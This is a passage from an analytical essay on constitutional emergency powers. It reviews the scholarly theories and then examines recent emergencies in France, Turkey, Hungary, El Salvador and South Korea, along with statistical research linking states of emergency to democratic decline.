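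Gross had predicted that police in his bomb case would either deny the torture or call it legal. He also notes that when American courts order federal officials to pay damages for violating someone's rights, the government almost always pays for them. If officials expect this, the uncertainty largely disappears. His proposal describes honourable conduct well, but it gives officials too little reason to behave that way.

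### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that courts and legislatures should mostly step aside in an emergency. *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defends relaxing constitutional limits so that the executive can act quickly. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) adds that judges should uphold any emergency measure that has a rational basis, because they know less than the executive about the threat and a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to many deaths. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that politics restrains presidents better than law does. A president needs votes, public support and the cooperation of people who doubt his motives, so he may bring members of the other party into his government or accept outside scrutiny to win their trust.

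In their article, Posner and Vermeule dispute the two main arguments against deference. One is the ratchet effect, the claim that powers rise in emergencies but don't fall afterward. They ask what mechanism would cause this, and why sensible people would agree to a temporary measure if they knew it would become permanent. They attribute the growth of executive power mainly to long-term changes in technology and population, and point out that individual rights have also expanded. They add that a ratchet might not be bad even if it existed.

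The second argument is that panic produces bad laws. The authors reply that frightened people cannot easily set aside their fear, and say they have found little evidence that constitutions or other laws can make people do so. Fear can also make people notice a danger they had wrongly ignored.

It is reasonable to ask what mechanism would make emergency powers ratchet, growing in a crisis and not shrinking afterwards. One is the requirement that Congress muster two-thirds majorities to end a national emergency against a president's will. Gross describes several others: the public gets used to new powers, new agencies outlive the crisis, and later governments can rely on court decisions made during it. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast, and it did not disown that ruling until 2018. These examples show that ratchets are possible, but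 not how common they are.

Posner and Vermeule (2004) also argue in *Emergencies and Political Change* that crises make good reforms possible. They credit the Civil War with the end of slavery, the Depression with social security, and the First World War with votes for American women. But Congress created social security by statute, and constitutional amendments abolished slavery and gave women the vote. These examples support the claim that a crisis can break a political deadlock better than they support the claim that judges should defer to an executive acting alone. However, Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, a wartime order, is a strong example in favor of deference.

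Political restraint is weakest when the people harmed by emergency measures cannot vote, as with foreign detainees. Posner and Vermeule reply in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracy is no more likely to fail such groups in an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct the failure during an emergency. Even if this is true, politics can restrain a leader only if elections take place, newspapers can publish and opponents are free. The law protects these conditions, and a court that always defers may let the government suspend those protections. Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977, but only when she chose to hold the election that parliament had postponed.

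### What judges can do

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, replies that judges can keep emergency government within the rule of law if they choose to. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that legality requires officials to have statutory authority, give reasons, hear the people they act against and treat them equally. In his view, judges should assume that an emergency statute respects these principles unless the legislature plainly says otherwise.

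He distinguishes legal black holes, where no law applies, from grey holes, where detainees have some procedural rights but too few to make a difference. He considers grey holes worse because they make lawless treatment look lawful. He objects to Gross's scheme for a similar reason, since a statute that forgives an illegal act gives it legal cover afterwards. He would rather design institutions that can handle secrets. Britain, for example, created a special commission to hear national security cases. Lawyers with security clearance see the secret evidence and argue for the person concerned, though they usually cannot discuss it with him.

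Britain's highest court had already given an example of what Dyzenhaus had in mind. In late 2001 the government derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the court ruled against the policy by eight to one. Nearly all the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but the government could not explain why it had to imprison foreign suspects when it left British suspects who posed the same kind of threat free. The court could see this without second-guessing secret intelligence. Parliament replaced the policy in March 2005 with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and applied to citizens too.

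The court had no power to strike down the statute or free the detainees, some of whom had already spent three years in prison. This fits a pattern Vermeule describes in *Holmes on Emergencies*, in which courts defer at first and reassert themselves later. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), he answers Dyzenhaus by arguing that black and grey holes are unavoidable, because American law already exempts many military and emergency decisions from normal procedures and judges apply vague standards such as "reasonable" more loosely in a crisis.

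Vermeule is probably right about how most judges behave. But the British case shows that a court can rule against an important security policy while the threat continues, and that a government will sometimes obey. Suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in 2005, four months after Parliament ended the detentions. The bombers were British or had lived in Britain since childhood, so a power to detain foreigners would have done little to stop them.

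### Emergency powers inside ordinary law

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino ask whether emergency power can stay separate from ordinary law-making. They describe an older model, going back to Rome, in which the holder of emergency powers may suspend the law for a short time but not permanently change it. They observe that stable democracies had almost stopped using the emergency clauses in their constitutions, and that legislatures instead passed ordinary statutes giving the executive special powers.

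Granting emergency powers by statute has advantages, since the legislature has to vote and courts can review the statute as they would any other. But emergency statutes belong to the same body of law as permanent ones, and often become permanent themselves. In November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Britain enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It was to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years, until a permanent terrorism law took its place in 2001.

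The change also creates a difficulty for Ackerman, whose rising majorities control an emergency only if the government has to declare one. When COVID-19 reached South Africa in March 2020, the government used an ordinary disaster statute instead of the constitution's emergency clause, so the 60 percent rule never applied. A minister could extend the state of disaster one month at a time without a vote in the National Assembly, and it lasted two years. A better rule would require rising majorities for particular powers, such as detention without trial, whichever law the government uses.

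### Emergency powers as a route to reform

All of these scholars except Posner and Vermeule treat lasting change as a danger. In *Emergency Powers for Good*, Chachko and Linos (2024) argue that courts should sometimes allow it. They observe that governments already use crises to make policy and then claim, implausibly, that the measures were no more than the crisis required. They would let a measure go further than the crisis requires if it follows a severe crisis, has a transparent procedure and a time limit, enjoys broad political consensus, and does not discriminate, even indirectly, against vulnerable groups. They intend this test only for stable democracies with strong courts.

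Donald Trump's border wall and Joe Biden's student debt plan both fail the test because they lacked consensus. President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes because President-elect Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of both houses supported it. Next Generation EU, the European Union's recovery programme after COVID-19, also passes. It roughly doubled the EU's budget and moved money from richer northern countries to poorer southern ones.

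Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that fear can make consensus appear to exist when it doesn't, because voters rally behind the government and critics fall silent. They work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that wants tighter limits on emergency powers. They point out that Bush rescued carmakers with money Congress had meant for banks, after the Senate had blocked a separate rescue. Congress had also refused to fund the border wall, so they see no principled difference between the two cases.

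Majorities in both houses favoured the car rescue, whereas majorities in both houses voted to end the wall emergency in 2019. In December 2008 the House passed the rescue by 237 to 170, and senators voted 52 to 35 to take it up, eight votes short of the 60 they needed. But a majority that cannot pass a bill under the Senate's own rules is a weak basis for spending money without a bill. Requiring a set number of votes, as Ackerman does, would also be safer than letting judges decide when enough leaders agree.

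Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, answer that consensus is only one of their requirements, and that the rule against discrimination and the time limits guard against agreement driven by fear. The critics have the better argument about time limits. Ending a power on a deadline doesn't undo changes that were designed to last, and the EU expects to be repaying its recovery debt until 2058. The European case is stronger on the question of consent. The treaty article behind much of the programme bypasses the European Parliament, but the borrowing also needed the approval of all 27 member states under their own constitutional rules. Those approvals, completed in May 2021, made the emergency procedure look much more like ordinary law-making.

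### Which claims could be tested

Much of this debate is about facts, and evidence could weaken most of the positions.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Support for emergency measures soon falls below 80 percent (Ackerman) | Larger majorities that last for years without new attacks |
| Uncertainty about forgiveness deters officials (Gross) | Officials who break the law in crises almost never pay a price |
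| Governments make no worse decisions in emergencies (Posner and Vermeule) | Later governments repeal or apologise for crisis measures much more often than other measures |
| Politics restrains the executive (Posner and Vermeule) | Leaders who face a close election use emergency powers as freely as those who do not |
| Judges can make governments change course (Dyzenhaus) | Governments usually ignore adverse rulings or restore the same policy under another name |
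| Emergency statutes tend to become permanent (Ferejohn and Pasquino) | Most expire on their original date |

Some of these tests are harder than they look. Judges may avoid cases in which they expect the government to disobey, so a high rate of compliance could reflect the judges' caution. A government that expects to lose in court may never adopt a policy at all, and a count of rulings would not include that effect. Researchers can compare countries to look for a ratchet, but they need to separate the effects of the emergency from those of the crisis behind it.

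Better data would not settle the dispute between Ackerman and Cole. Even if they agreed on how many innocent people a dragnet would catch and how much it would reassure the public, they could still disagree about whether the state may detain those people.

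## Recent emergencies that lasted and recent ones that ended

Five emergencies declared since 2015 show how temporary powers become permanent and how a country can restore its checks and balances. Turkey, France, Hungary and El Salvador each kept emergency powers for about two years or longer, while South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours.

| Country | Reason given | In force | Renewals | How it ended |
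|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Terrorist attacks | November 2015 to November 2017 | 6 | A new statute replaced it |
| Turkey | Attempted coup | July 2016 to July 2018 | 7 | It lapsed, and a new statute kept several powers |
| Hungary | COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine | March 2020 to May 2026, with short gaps | Many | It lapsed after the government lost an election |
| El Salvador | Gang killings | Since March 2022 | 57 | Still in force |
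| South Korea | Alleged anti-state forces | 3 to 4 December 2024 | None | The National Assembly voted to end it |

Governments made the long emergencies last by renewing them repeatedly, moving emergency powers into ordinary law, replacing people who might have objected, and changing the constitution while the emergency was in force. France used only the first two methods. The other three countries used all four, although Hungary and El Salvador had begun to replace judges before their emergencies started.

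### Serial renewal

In late March 2022 gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. At President Nayib Bukele's request, the Legislative Assembly declared a *régimen de excepción*, or state of exception. Police could now hold a suspect for 15 days instead of three before taking him to a judge, and did not have to tell him why they had arrested him. The constitution limits such a suspension of rights to 30 days but allows an extension for the same period if the original circumstances continue. The Assembly has treated this as permission for any number of extensions. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports the 57th, which runs until 27 December 2026.

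In El Salvador, 57 of the Assembly's 60 members voted for the previous extension. According to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026), its purpose was to preserve the security gains already made. This reasoning could justify extending the emergency indefinitely, because a government can cite high crime as evidence that the emergency is needed and low crime as evidence that it is working. The vote also counts against Ackerman's prediction that support for an emergency will soon fall below 80 percent, since support was still at 95 percent after more than four years.

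The gains are large. Figures in News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) imply 114 days without a homicide between Bukele's inauguration in June 2019 and the start of the emergency, and 1,212 from then until late September 2026. The share of days without a homicide rose from about one in nine to about three in four. The murder rate had already fallen from 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 18 in 2021, so most of the decline came before the emergency. But the earlier decline may have depended partly on secret deals between officials and gang leaders, which the United States Treasury alleged in 2021. The emergency also broke the gangs' control of whole neighbourhoods, where they had extorted money from shopkeepers and bus drivers for years. Official homicide figures leave out suspects killed by the police, but this is unlikely to explain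 so large a change.

The harm falls mainly on detainees and their families. Police and soldiers had arrested more than 85,000 people by early 2025, about 1.4 percent of the population, and most had not had a trial. The government has admitted releasing some 8,000 people as innocent. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, so most Salvadorans evidently thought the drop in crime was worth this harm. That drop is a good argument for having arrested gang leaders in 2022, but a much weaker one for still denying suspects a prompt hearing in 2026.

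France's renewals show that a government can be reluctant to end an emergency even when it doubts the powers are still useful. On 13 November 2015 terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 statute, which requires parliament to approve any emergency lasting more than 12 days. Police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, concluded that most of its usefulness had passed, but parliament extended it five more times.

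On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. The attack happened while the emergency powers were in force, so it was at best weak evidence that they worked. But if Hollande had let them lapse a few days later, he would have been blamed for any further attack.

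Hungary's parliament removed the need to renew emergency decrees at the start of the epidemic. Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, lets the government declare a "state of danger" and issue decrees that override statutes. In March 2020 each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament approved it. *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)* (Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, 2025) explains how an enabling act, in force from 31 March to 17 June, let decrees continue without individual approval. Parliament could withdraw this permission, but Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally held two thirds of the seats. Parliament kept sitting throughout, so the two parties could not claim that the epidemic had prevented it from reviewing decrees.

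The government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees in the following years, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, writes that many had nothing to do with the stated emergency. For example, the government used the war in Ukraine as the legal reason for a decree that forbade banks to remove cash machines and another that gave the justice minister access to the files of a criminal investigation (European Commission, *2026 Rule of Law Report*, 2026).

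### From emergency power to ordinary law

France ended its emergency on 1 November 2017 with a statute that kept milder versions of the main powers. The interior minister could still restrict a suspect's movements, but to a municipality instead of a home. Police could still search a house without evidence of a crime, but they now needed a judge's permission. Local officials could set up security zones with searches at the entrance and close places of worship that promoted terrorism. The statute set these four powers to expire in December 2020, but Parliament extended the deadline to July 2021 and then made the powers permanent.

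France's 2017 statute wrote some emergency powers into ordinary law, but elections and courts continued to check the government. The French held regional elections in December 2015 and presidential and parliamentary elections in 2017, all during the emergency. The Socialists, who had declared it, lost the presidency and most of their seats. The Constitutional Council struck down the rule that let police copy data from computers during searches, and later a power that prefects had used to keep individuals away from demonstrations. A future majority can repeal the 2017 statute by an ordinary vote, but the people it affects are mostly Muslim and have little influence on any majority.

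Turkey, like France, turned emergency measures into a statute with an expiry date, but the Turkish measures were harsher. Its state of emergency lapsed in July 2018, and within a week parliament passed a law that kept several of the powers for three years. Police could hold suspects in some cases for up to 12 days without charge, governors could bar people from an area for 15 days, and ministries could continue to dismiss employees for alleged links to terrorism. Parliament extended parts of the law in 2021. The important difference between the French and Turkish laws was who could review them. By 2018 Turkey had replaced a large part of its judiciary, and its government had little reason to fear losing a case.

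Hungary moved emergency powers into ordinary law. When the government ended its first state of danger in June 2020, parliament passed a law of 410 articles, known as Lex COVID, that kept many emergency rules in force. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján point out that parliament also created an "epidemic alert", which the government can declare by itself to gain many of the same powers. El Salvador's Assembly also made a lasting change to criminal procedure. Days after declaring the emergency in 2022, it abolished the two-year limit on holding suspected gang members before trial, a change that does not depend on the emergency's monthly renewal.

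### Replacing the people who could object

Judges and officials appointed during an emergency may stay for decades, while a legislature can repeal a statute in a day. Turkey replaced by far the most judges and officials. On the night of 15 July 2016, rebel officers bombed parliament and tried to seize Istanbul and Ankara, and about 250 people died resisting them. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had spent years placing supporters in the army, the police and the courts. The government had good reason to remove officers who had joined the coup, and probably to suspend some others while it investigated them.

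The day after the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the council in charge of the judiciary suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, which suggests that somebody had prepared the list earlier. Police also arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. The cabinet then dismissed public employees, including tens of thousands of teachers, by listing their names in emergency decrees. The decrees gave no individual reasons and barred those named from public employment for life.

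In October 2016 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that it could not review emergency decrees at all, although it had reviewed some in the 1990s. Two of its judges had just gone to prison. The dismissals removed the government's opponents and frightened those who might have reversed them. In 2017, partly under pressure from the Council of Europe, Turkey created a commission to hear complaints. By the time it finished in January 2023, it had rejected about 86 percent of some 127,000 applications.

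In El Salvador, by contrast, the ruling party replaced senior judges before the emergency began. On 1 May 2021, its first day in session, a new Assembly controlled by Bukele's party dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. It later forced roughly a third of the country's judges to retire. When the emergency began ten months after the dismissals, the chamber that might have questioned its renewal was made up of judges the ruling party had chosen.

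Hungary did not need to dismiss its constitutional judges during the emergency either. Fidesz had changed the nomination rules after 2010 so that a two-thirds majority could fill vacancies without the opposition, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee reports that it appointed loyal judges, including former members of parliament. A government can also avoid a ruling by replacing a decree before the court decides. In 2025 the Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency measures and decided none on the merits. According to the European Commission, it rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the disputed rule was no longer in force.

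### Changing the constitution under emergency

Erdoğan had wanted a stronger presidency for years before the coup attempt. In January 2017 parliament approved 18 constitutional amendments with 339 votes, nine more than it needed to call a referendum. About a dozen opposition members were in prison at the time, including both leaders of the main Kurdish party. The referendum took place on 16 April, while the state of emergency was still in force. Governors could ban meetings, and decrees had closed well over a hundred newspapers, broadcasters and other media outlets.

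The Turkish amendments abolished the office of prime minister, let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval, and gave him the power to declare future emergencies himself. Voters approved them by 51.4 percent to 48.6, so they would have failed if about one voter in seventy had switched from yes to no. Nobody can show that the emergency changed the result, since Erdoğan had many supporters and state television favoured him before 2016 too. But the vote was close enough that even modest obstacles to one side's campaign may have decided it.

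Hungary changed its emergency rules during an emergency. A 2020 amendment concentrated the power to issue emergency decrees in the government. Earlier rules had given some of that power to the president of the republic or a special defence council. In May 2022 another amendment allowed the government to declare a state of danger because of a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country, and on 25 May it declared one over the war in Ukraine. The government had real problems to deal with, such as refugees and energy prices, but a war in a neighbouring country can last for years, and Hungary could not end this one. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján identify this ground as the reason the emergency became permanent.

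El Salvador's constitution used to require two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, so that voters could respond in the election between the two votes. In January 2025 the Assembly removed this requirement. That July it abolished the limit on presidential re-election in a single evening, by 57 votes to three.

France came closer to writing the state of emergency into its constitution than its later record suggests. After the Paris attacks, Hollande proposed an amendment that would do this and also create a power to strip convicted terrorists of French nationality. Both houses had to pass the same text, and the opposition controlled the Senate. The houses could not agree on the nationality clause, so Hollande abandoned the whole plan in March 2016, and the state of emergency remained governed by ordinary statute.

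### How Hungary's emergency ended

In October 2025 Hungary's parliament extended the state of danger until May 2026, so it would still be in force during the parliamentary election in April. Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports that a minister promised the extension would not affect the vote. The co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee told Telex that the government could not postpone the election, because the president sets the date, but could change election rules by decree.

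The government used its powers against opponents before the vote. In February 2026 it issued a decree that ended pending lawsuits over a tax on municipalities. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) describes the decree as aimed at cities run by the opposition. The judges' self-governing council challenged it within weeks. On 6 May, after Orbán had lost the election, the Constitutional Court annulled the provisions on court cases. The court had not ruled against any emergency measure in 2025, so the election result may have influenced the judges, but the timing does not prove that it did.

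Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election on 12 April with a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May, even though he had promised to restore the rule of law. About 160 emergency decrees were still in force, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), and all would lapse when the emergency ended. They included price caps and debt relief for farmers, which people had come to rely on. The outgoing government refused. The new parliament therefore turned emergency decrees into statutes at its first sitting, on 9 May, and the state of danger expired on 13 May.

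The new government had thus moved emergency measures into ordinary law, as Fidesz had done before it. It had a much better case for doing so, because a newly elected parliament was trying to avoid legal chaos and, according to Daily News Hungary, most of the farmers' payment relief would end on 30 November. But the episode shows that a long emergency is hard to end cleanly, even for a new government that wants to.

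Hungary's new parliament has since abolished an office that investigated civil society groups, and in July it passed an amendment giving judges more say over who runs the courts. Tisza's two-thirds majority made this possible, because Fidesz had put many rules into laws that take a two-thirds vote to change. A narrower victory would have ended the state of danger but left most of the system behind it in place. The same majority lets Magyar's government pass almost anything it wants, and in June parliament extended the use of exceptional legislative procedures until the end of the year.

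A separate "crisis situation caused by mass immigration", declared in March 2016, continued after the state of danger ended. It was still in force in September 2026, when Euronews' *A migrációs vészhelyzet kivezetése lehet az uniós bírság megoldása* (2026) reported that phasing it out might help end a European Union fine of one million euros a day.

Hungary regained its checks and balances through an election, as India had in 1977. Hungary's courts and parliament contributed little. Orbán kept a large advantage in money and media, but the opposition could campaign and officials counted the votes honestly.

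### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's checks worked at a much earlier step. A majority of the National Assembly could still vote to end President Yoon's martial law, so on the night of 3 December 2024 the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could reach the chamber before soldiers stopped them. The times below are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:17 p.m. | Yoon meets 11 cabinet members for about five minutes |
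| 10:27 p.m. | He declares martial law on television |
| 10:48 p.m. | Police begin to block the Assembly's gates |
| 11:00 p.m. | The ban on political activity takes effect |
| 11:06 p.m. | Police let members and staff in again |
| 11:37 p.m. | Police shut the gates completely, and some members climb the walls |
| 11:48 p.m. | The first special forces helicopters land in the grounds |
| 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break a window and enter the main building |
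| 12:48 a.m. | The speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the sitting |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it, and the cabinet approves soon afterwards |

The vote came only 27 minutes after the soldiers entered. Woo had himself climbed a wall to get in, and he made colleagues wait until the motion was formally ready so that nobody could challenge the vote later.

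The Assembly was also willing to use its power, and one controlled by the president's party might not have been. Opposition parties held 192 seats, and 18 members of Yoon's party joined them in the vote. That party's leader had publicly called the declaration wrong within half an hour. El Salvador's Assembly, by contrast, has met freely every month since 2022 and has never refused to renew the emergency.

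### Soldiers who hesitated and citizens who turned out

The helicopters arrived late because they needed permission to enter restricted airspace over the capital. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the officer responsible for granting it, later testified that he refused several times because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the troops by about 40 minutes, longer than the time between their entry into the building and the vote. Without the delay, soldiers could have been inside well before midnight, when fewer members had arrived.

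Officers also held back. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon called him around 12:30 a.m., said there did not yet seem to be a quorum, and told him to break down the door and drag the members out. Kwak did not order his men to do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River. Yoon denied giving such an order, but the Constitutional Court believed the officers.

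Their accounts should be treated with some caution. Officers who faced prosecution had reason to stress their reluctance, and troops did fly in, break windows and push through the corridors. Some of the hesitation was probably confusion, since many soldiers had learned of martial law from television or their phones. Fear of punishment may also have played a part. Every officer of Kwak's generation knew that South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for their roles in the 1979 coup and the 1980 killing of protesters.

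Whatever their motives, the officers made a difference without mutinying, by asking for clearer orders, moving slowly or failing to pass an order on. An order to seize a parliament has to go through many people, and each of them can delay it by a few minutes. This protection is unreliable. In February 2020 armed soldiers followed Bukele into El Salvador's legislature, apparently without hesitation, when he wanted it to approve a loan.

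Thousands of people went to the Assembly that night. They helped members over the walls and stood in front of military vehicles, while staff inside piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Many filmed what they saw, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his own climb over the fence. The crowd probably made the soldiers more hesitant, because clearing a path would have meant hurting unarmed people on live video, so it is hard to separate the effect of the crowd from that of the soldiers' restraint. The Constitutional Court later credited both the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with allowing the Assembly to vote so quickly.

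### Yoon's removal and trials

The vote ended martial law but left Yoon in office and in command of the army. Impeachment required 200 votes, and the first attempt, on 7 December, failed because almost all of his party's members left the chamber. A week later, after large protests, the Assembly impeached him by 204 to 85, with at least 12 votes from his own party.

The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes, so any one of them could have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies. The Assembly impeached him too, and his successor appointed two more judges on 31 December 2024. All eight judges voted to remove Yoon on 4 April 2025. Governments elsewhere have put so much effort into court appointments because a single judge can decide a case like this.

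Lee won the early election in June 2025. A court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026, and he has appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate on martial law, falsified the official proclamation to hide this, and used his security service to resist arrest. Several of the 11 ministers at the five-minute meeting testified that he had simply told them his decision. Nine other ministers received notice of the meeting too late or not at all.

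In the most recent judgment, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court found Yoon guilty of aiding the enemy by sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 and reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors argued that he wanted to provoke North Korea into giving him a pretext for martial law. The members who voted at 1 a.m. knew nothing about the drones, but they could still end the emergency because the constitution did not require them to prove that the danger Yoon claimed was false.

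## What the statistics show about emergencies and democratic decline

The emergencies in Turkey and South Korea are well known because they were so extreme, but most emergencies are nothing like them. Researchers have compared dozens of countries over several decades to learn how often emergencies harm democracy. Democracies decline more often under a state of emergency, but it is much less certain that the emergencies cause the decline.

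### The 75 percent figure

Lührmann and Rooney (2020) conducted the first statistical test of the link between states of emergency and democratic decline in *Autocratization by Decree*. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney measured democratic erosion with data from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate the democratic institutions of individual countries. Political scientists call a measurable decline in these institutions autocratization. Under V-Dem's usual method, an episode of decline begins when a country's score, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop reaches 0.1. This method picks up slow decline as well as coups. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial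 state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney report 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown.

They took their record of emergencies from two existing sources. One, which Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss compiled in *Emergency and Escape*, covers 1976 to 2007, so the record for the last nine years comes only from the other. They then compared democracies that had a declared emergency with those that did not, adjusting for conditions such as economic development and inequality. This comparison does not separate mild emergencies from severe ones, and it misses governments that obtained similar powers from ordinary statutes.

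A year earlier, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) had put the increase at 59 percent. Both versions cover 60 democracies and the same years, so the higher figure probably reflects a change in the coding or the model rather than new cases. A small change would have been enough, so neither percentage should be treated as precise. If democracies spent one year in five under an emergency, and we ignore the adjustments for other conditions, an increase of 59 percent would mean that about 15 of the 54 declines happened under an emergency, and an increase of 75 percent would mean about 16.

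A relative increase also means little without a base rate. The table below uses three assumed yearly risks of decline for a democracy with no emergency.

| Assumed yearly risk without an emergency | Under an emergency, if 59 percent higher | Under an emergency, if 75 percent higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth. If all 60 countries had been democracies for all 43 years, 54 declines would be a rate of about 2 percent a year. The real rate was somewhat higher because many of them became democracies later. At 2 percent, the risk of decline is about 10 percent over five years without an emergency and about 16 percent over five years under one. That is a serious increase, but most emergencies would still pass without a decline. If democracies spent a fifth of their time under emergencies, only about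 seven of the 54 declines would have been due to emergencies, even if emergencies caused the whole difference in risk.

Good Authority also reports that democracy collapsed in 86 percent of the cases in which a significant decline coincided with an emergency. The rate is similar for declines in general. V-Dem's data for 1900 to 2019 contain 96 episodes of decline in democracies, with or without an emergency, and 77 of them (about 80 percent) ended in breakdown.

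### Do emergencies cause the decline?

A coup attempt or a deep recession can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also damage democracy directly. A leader may also declare an emergency because he already plans to weaken the courts. In either case, emergencies and democratic decline would occur together even if emergency powers had no effect.

Adjusting for development and inequality helps a little, since poor or unequal countries may have both more emergencies and weaker democracies. But these conditions change too slowly to explain why a government declares an emergency in one year and not the year before. Researchers can also adjust for wars and terrorist attacks, but they have no measure of leaders' intentions.

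There is good reason to think the problem is real. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe derogation from human rights treaties as a rational response to domestic political uncertainty, and that uncertainty could easily harm democracy by itself. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that during an economic crisis, governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil.

In several countries, democracy had also begun to decline before the emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's decline to 2010 and South Korea's to 2013, and describes how Turkey's government had tightened its control over judges and the media before the coup attempt of 2016. It concludes that emergencies accelerated the decline in the five countries it compared. The full study, Dagan and Benvenisty's *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (2026), includes only countries where democracy had declined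 substantially, so it can show how leaders exploit emergencies but not how often an emergency leaves a democracy unharmed.

Natural disasters offer a better test, because leaders cannot cause them. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, separated emergencies by their cause in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over natural disasters had no association with democratic decline, whereas those over domestic, man-made events did. If emergency powers were dangerous in themselves, one would expect at least some decline after disasters too. The result fits better with the view that much of the decline comes from political conflict or from leaders who exploit it. But the powers themselves could still be harmful, because a flood emergency is often short and may involve only a few of them.

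Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. This is encouraging, but a country with such institutions is probably also less likely to elect a leader who wants to abuse emergency powers.

Emergency powers may also cause crises. Rooney argues in his dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, that strong emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises in which they can use them. He examined 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments in democracies since 1816. To separate the effect of the powers from that of a dangerous environment, he used the specificity of each constitution as an instrument, a variable that affects the strength of emergency powers but should not affect conflict in any other way. This design is stronger than adjusting for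 a list of conditions if that assumption holds. It might not, because people who distrust one another may write more specific constitutions and also fight more.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness and also make the patient worse. In the 2020 version, they dropped the comparison from the summary and wrote of evidence that "strongly suggests" emergencies circumvent democratic processes. The comparison still describes their findings better, because a larger association is not stronger evidence of a cause.

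### Whether better clauses help

Bjørnskov and Voigt score the emergency rules in each constitution on six features. Three concern how hard it is to declare an emergency: who declares it, who must agree, and what grounds are acceptable. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the media.

Where emergencies were easier to declare, governments declared more of them over natural disasters, but not more over political turmoil. This is discouraging for anyone drafting a constitution, because Peltz connects democratic decline with the political emergencies. A leader who wants an emergency for political reasons may be willing to overcome more obstacles to declare one.

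The same two researchers tested the main practical argument for emergency powers, that they save lives. They compared the number of people killed in years when a natural disaster affected at least one person in a thousand, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They adjusted for the number of people affected, national income, the type of government and the previous year's deaths. More people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. How hard it was overall to declare an emergency made no clear difference.

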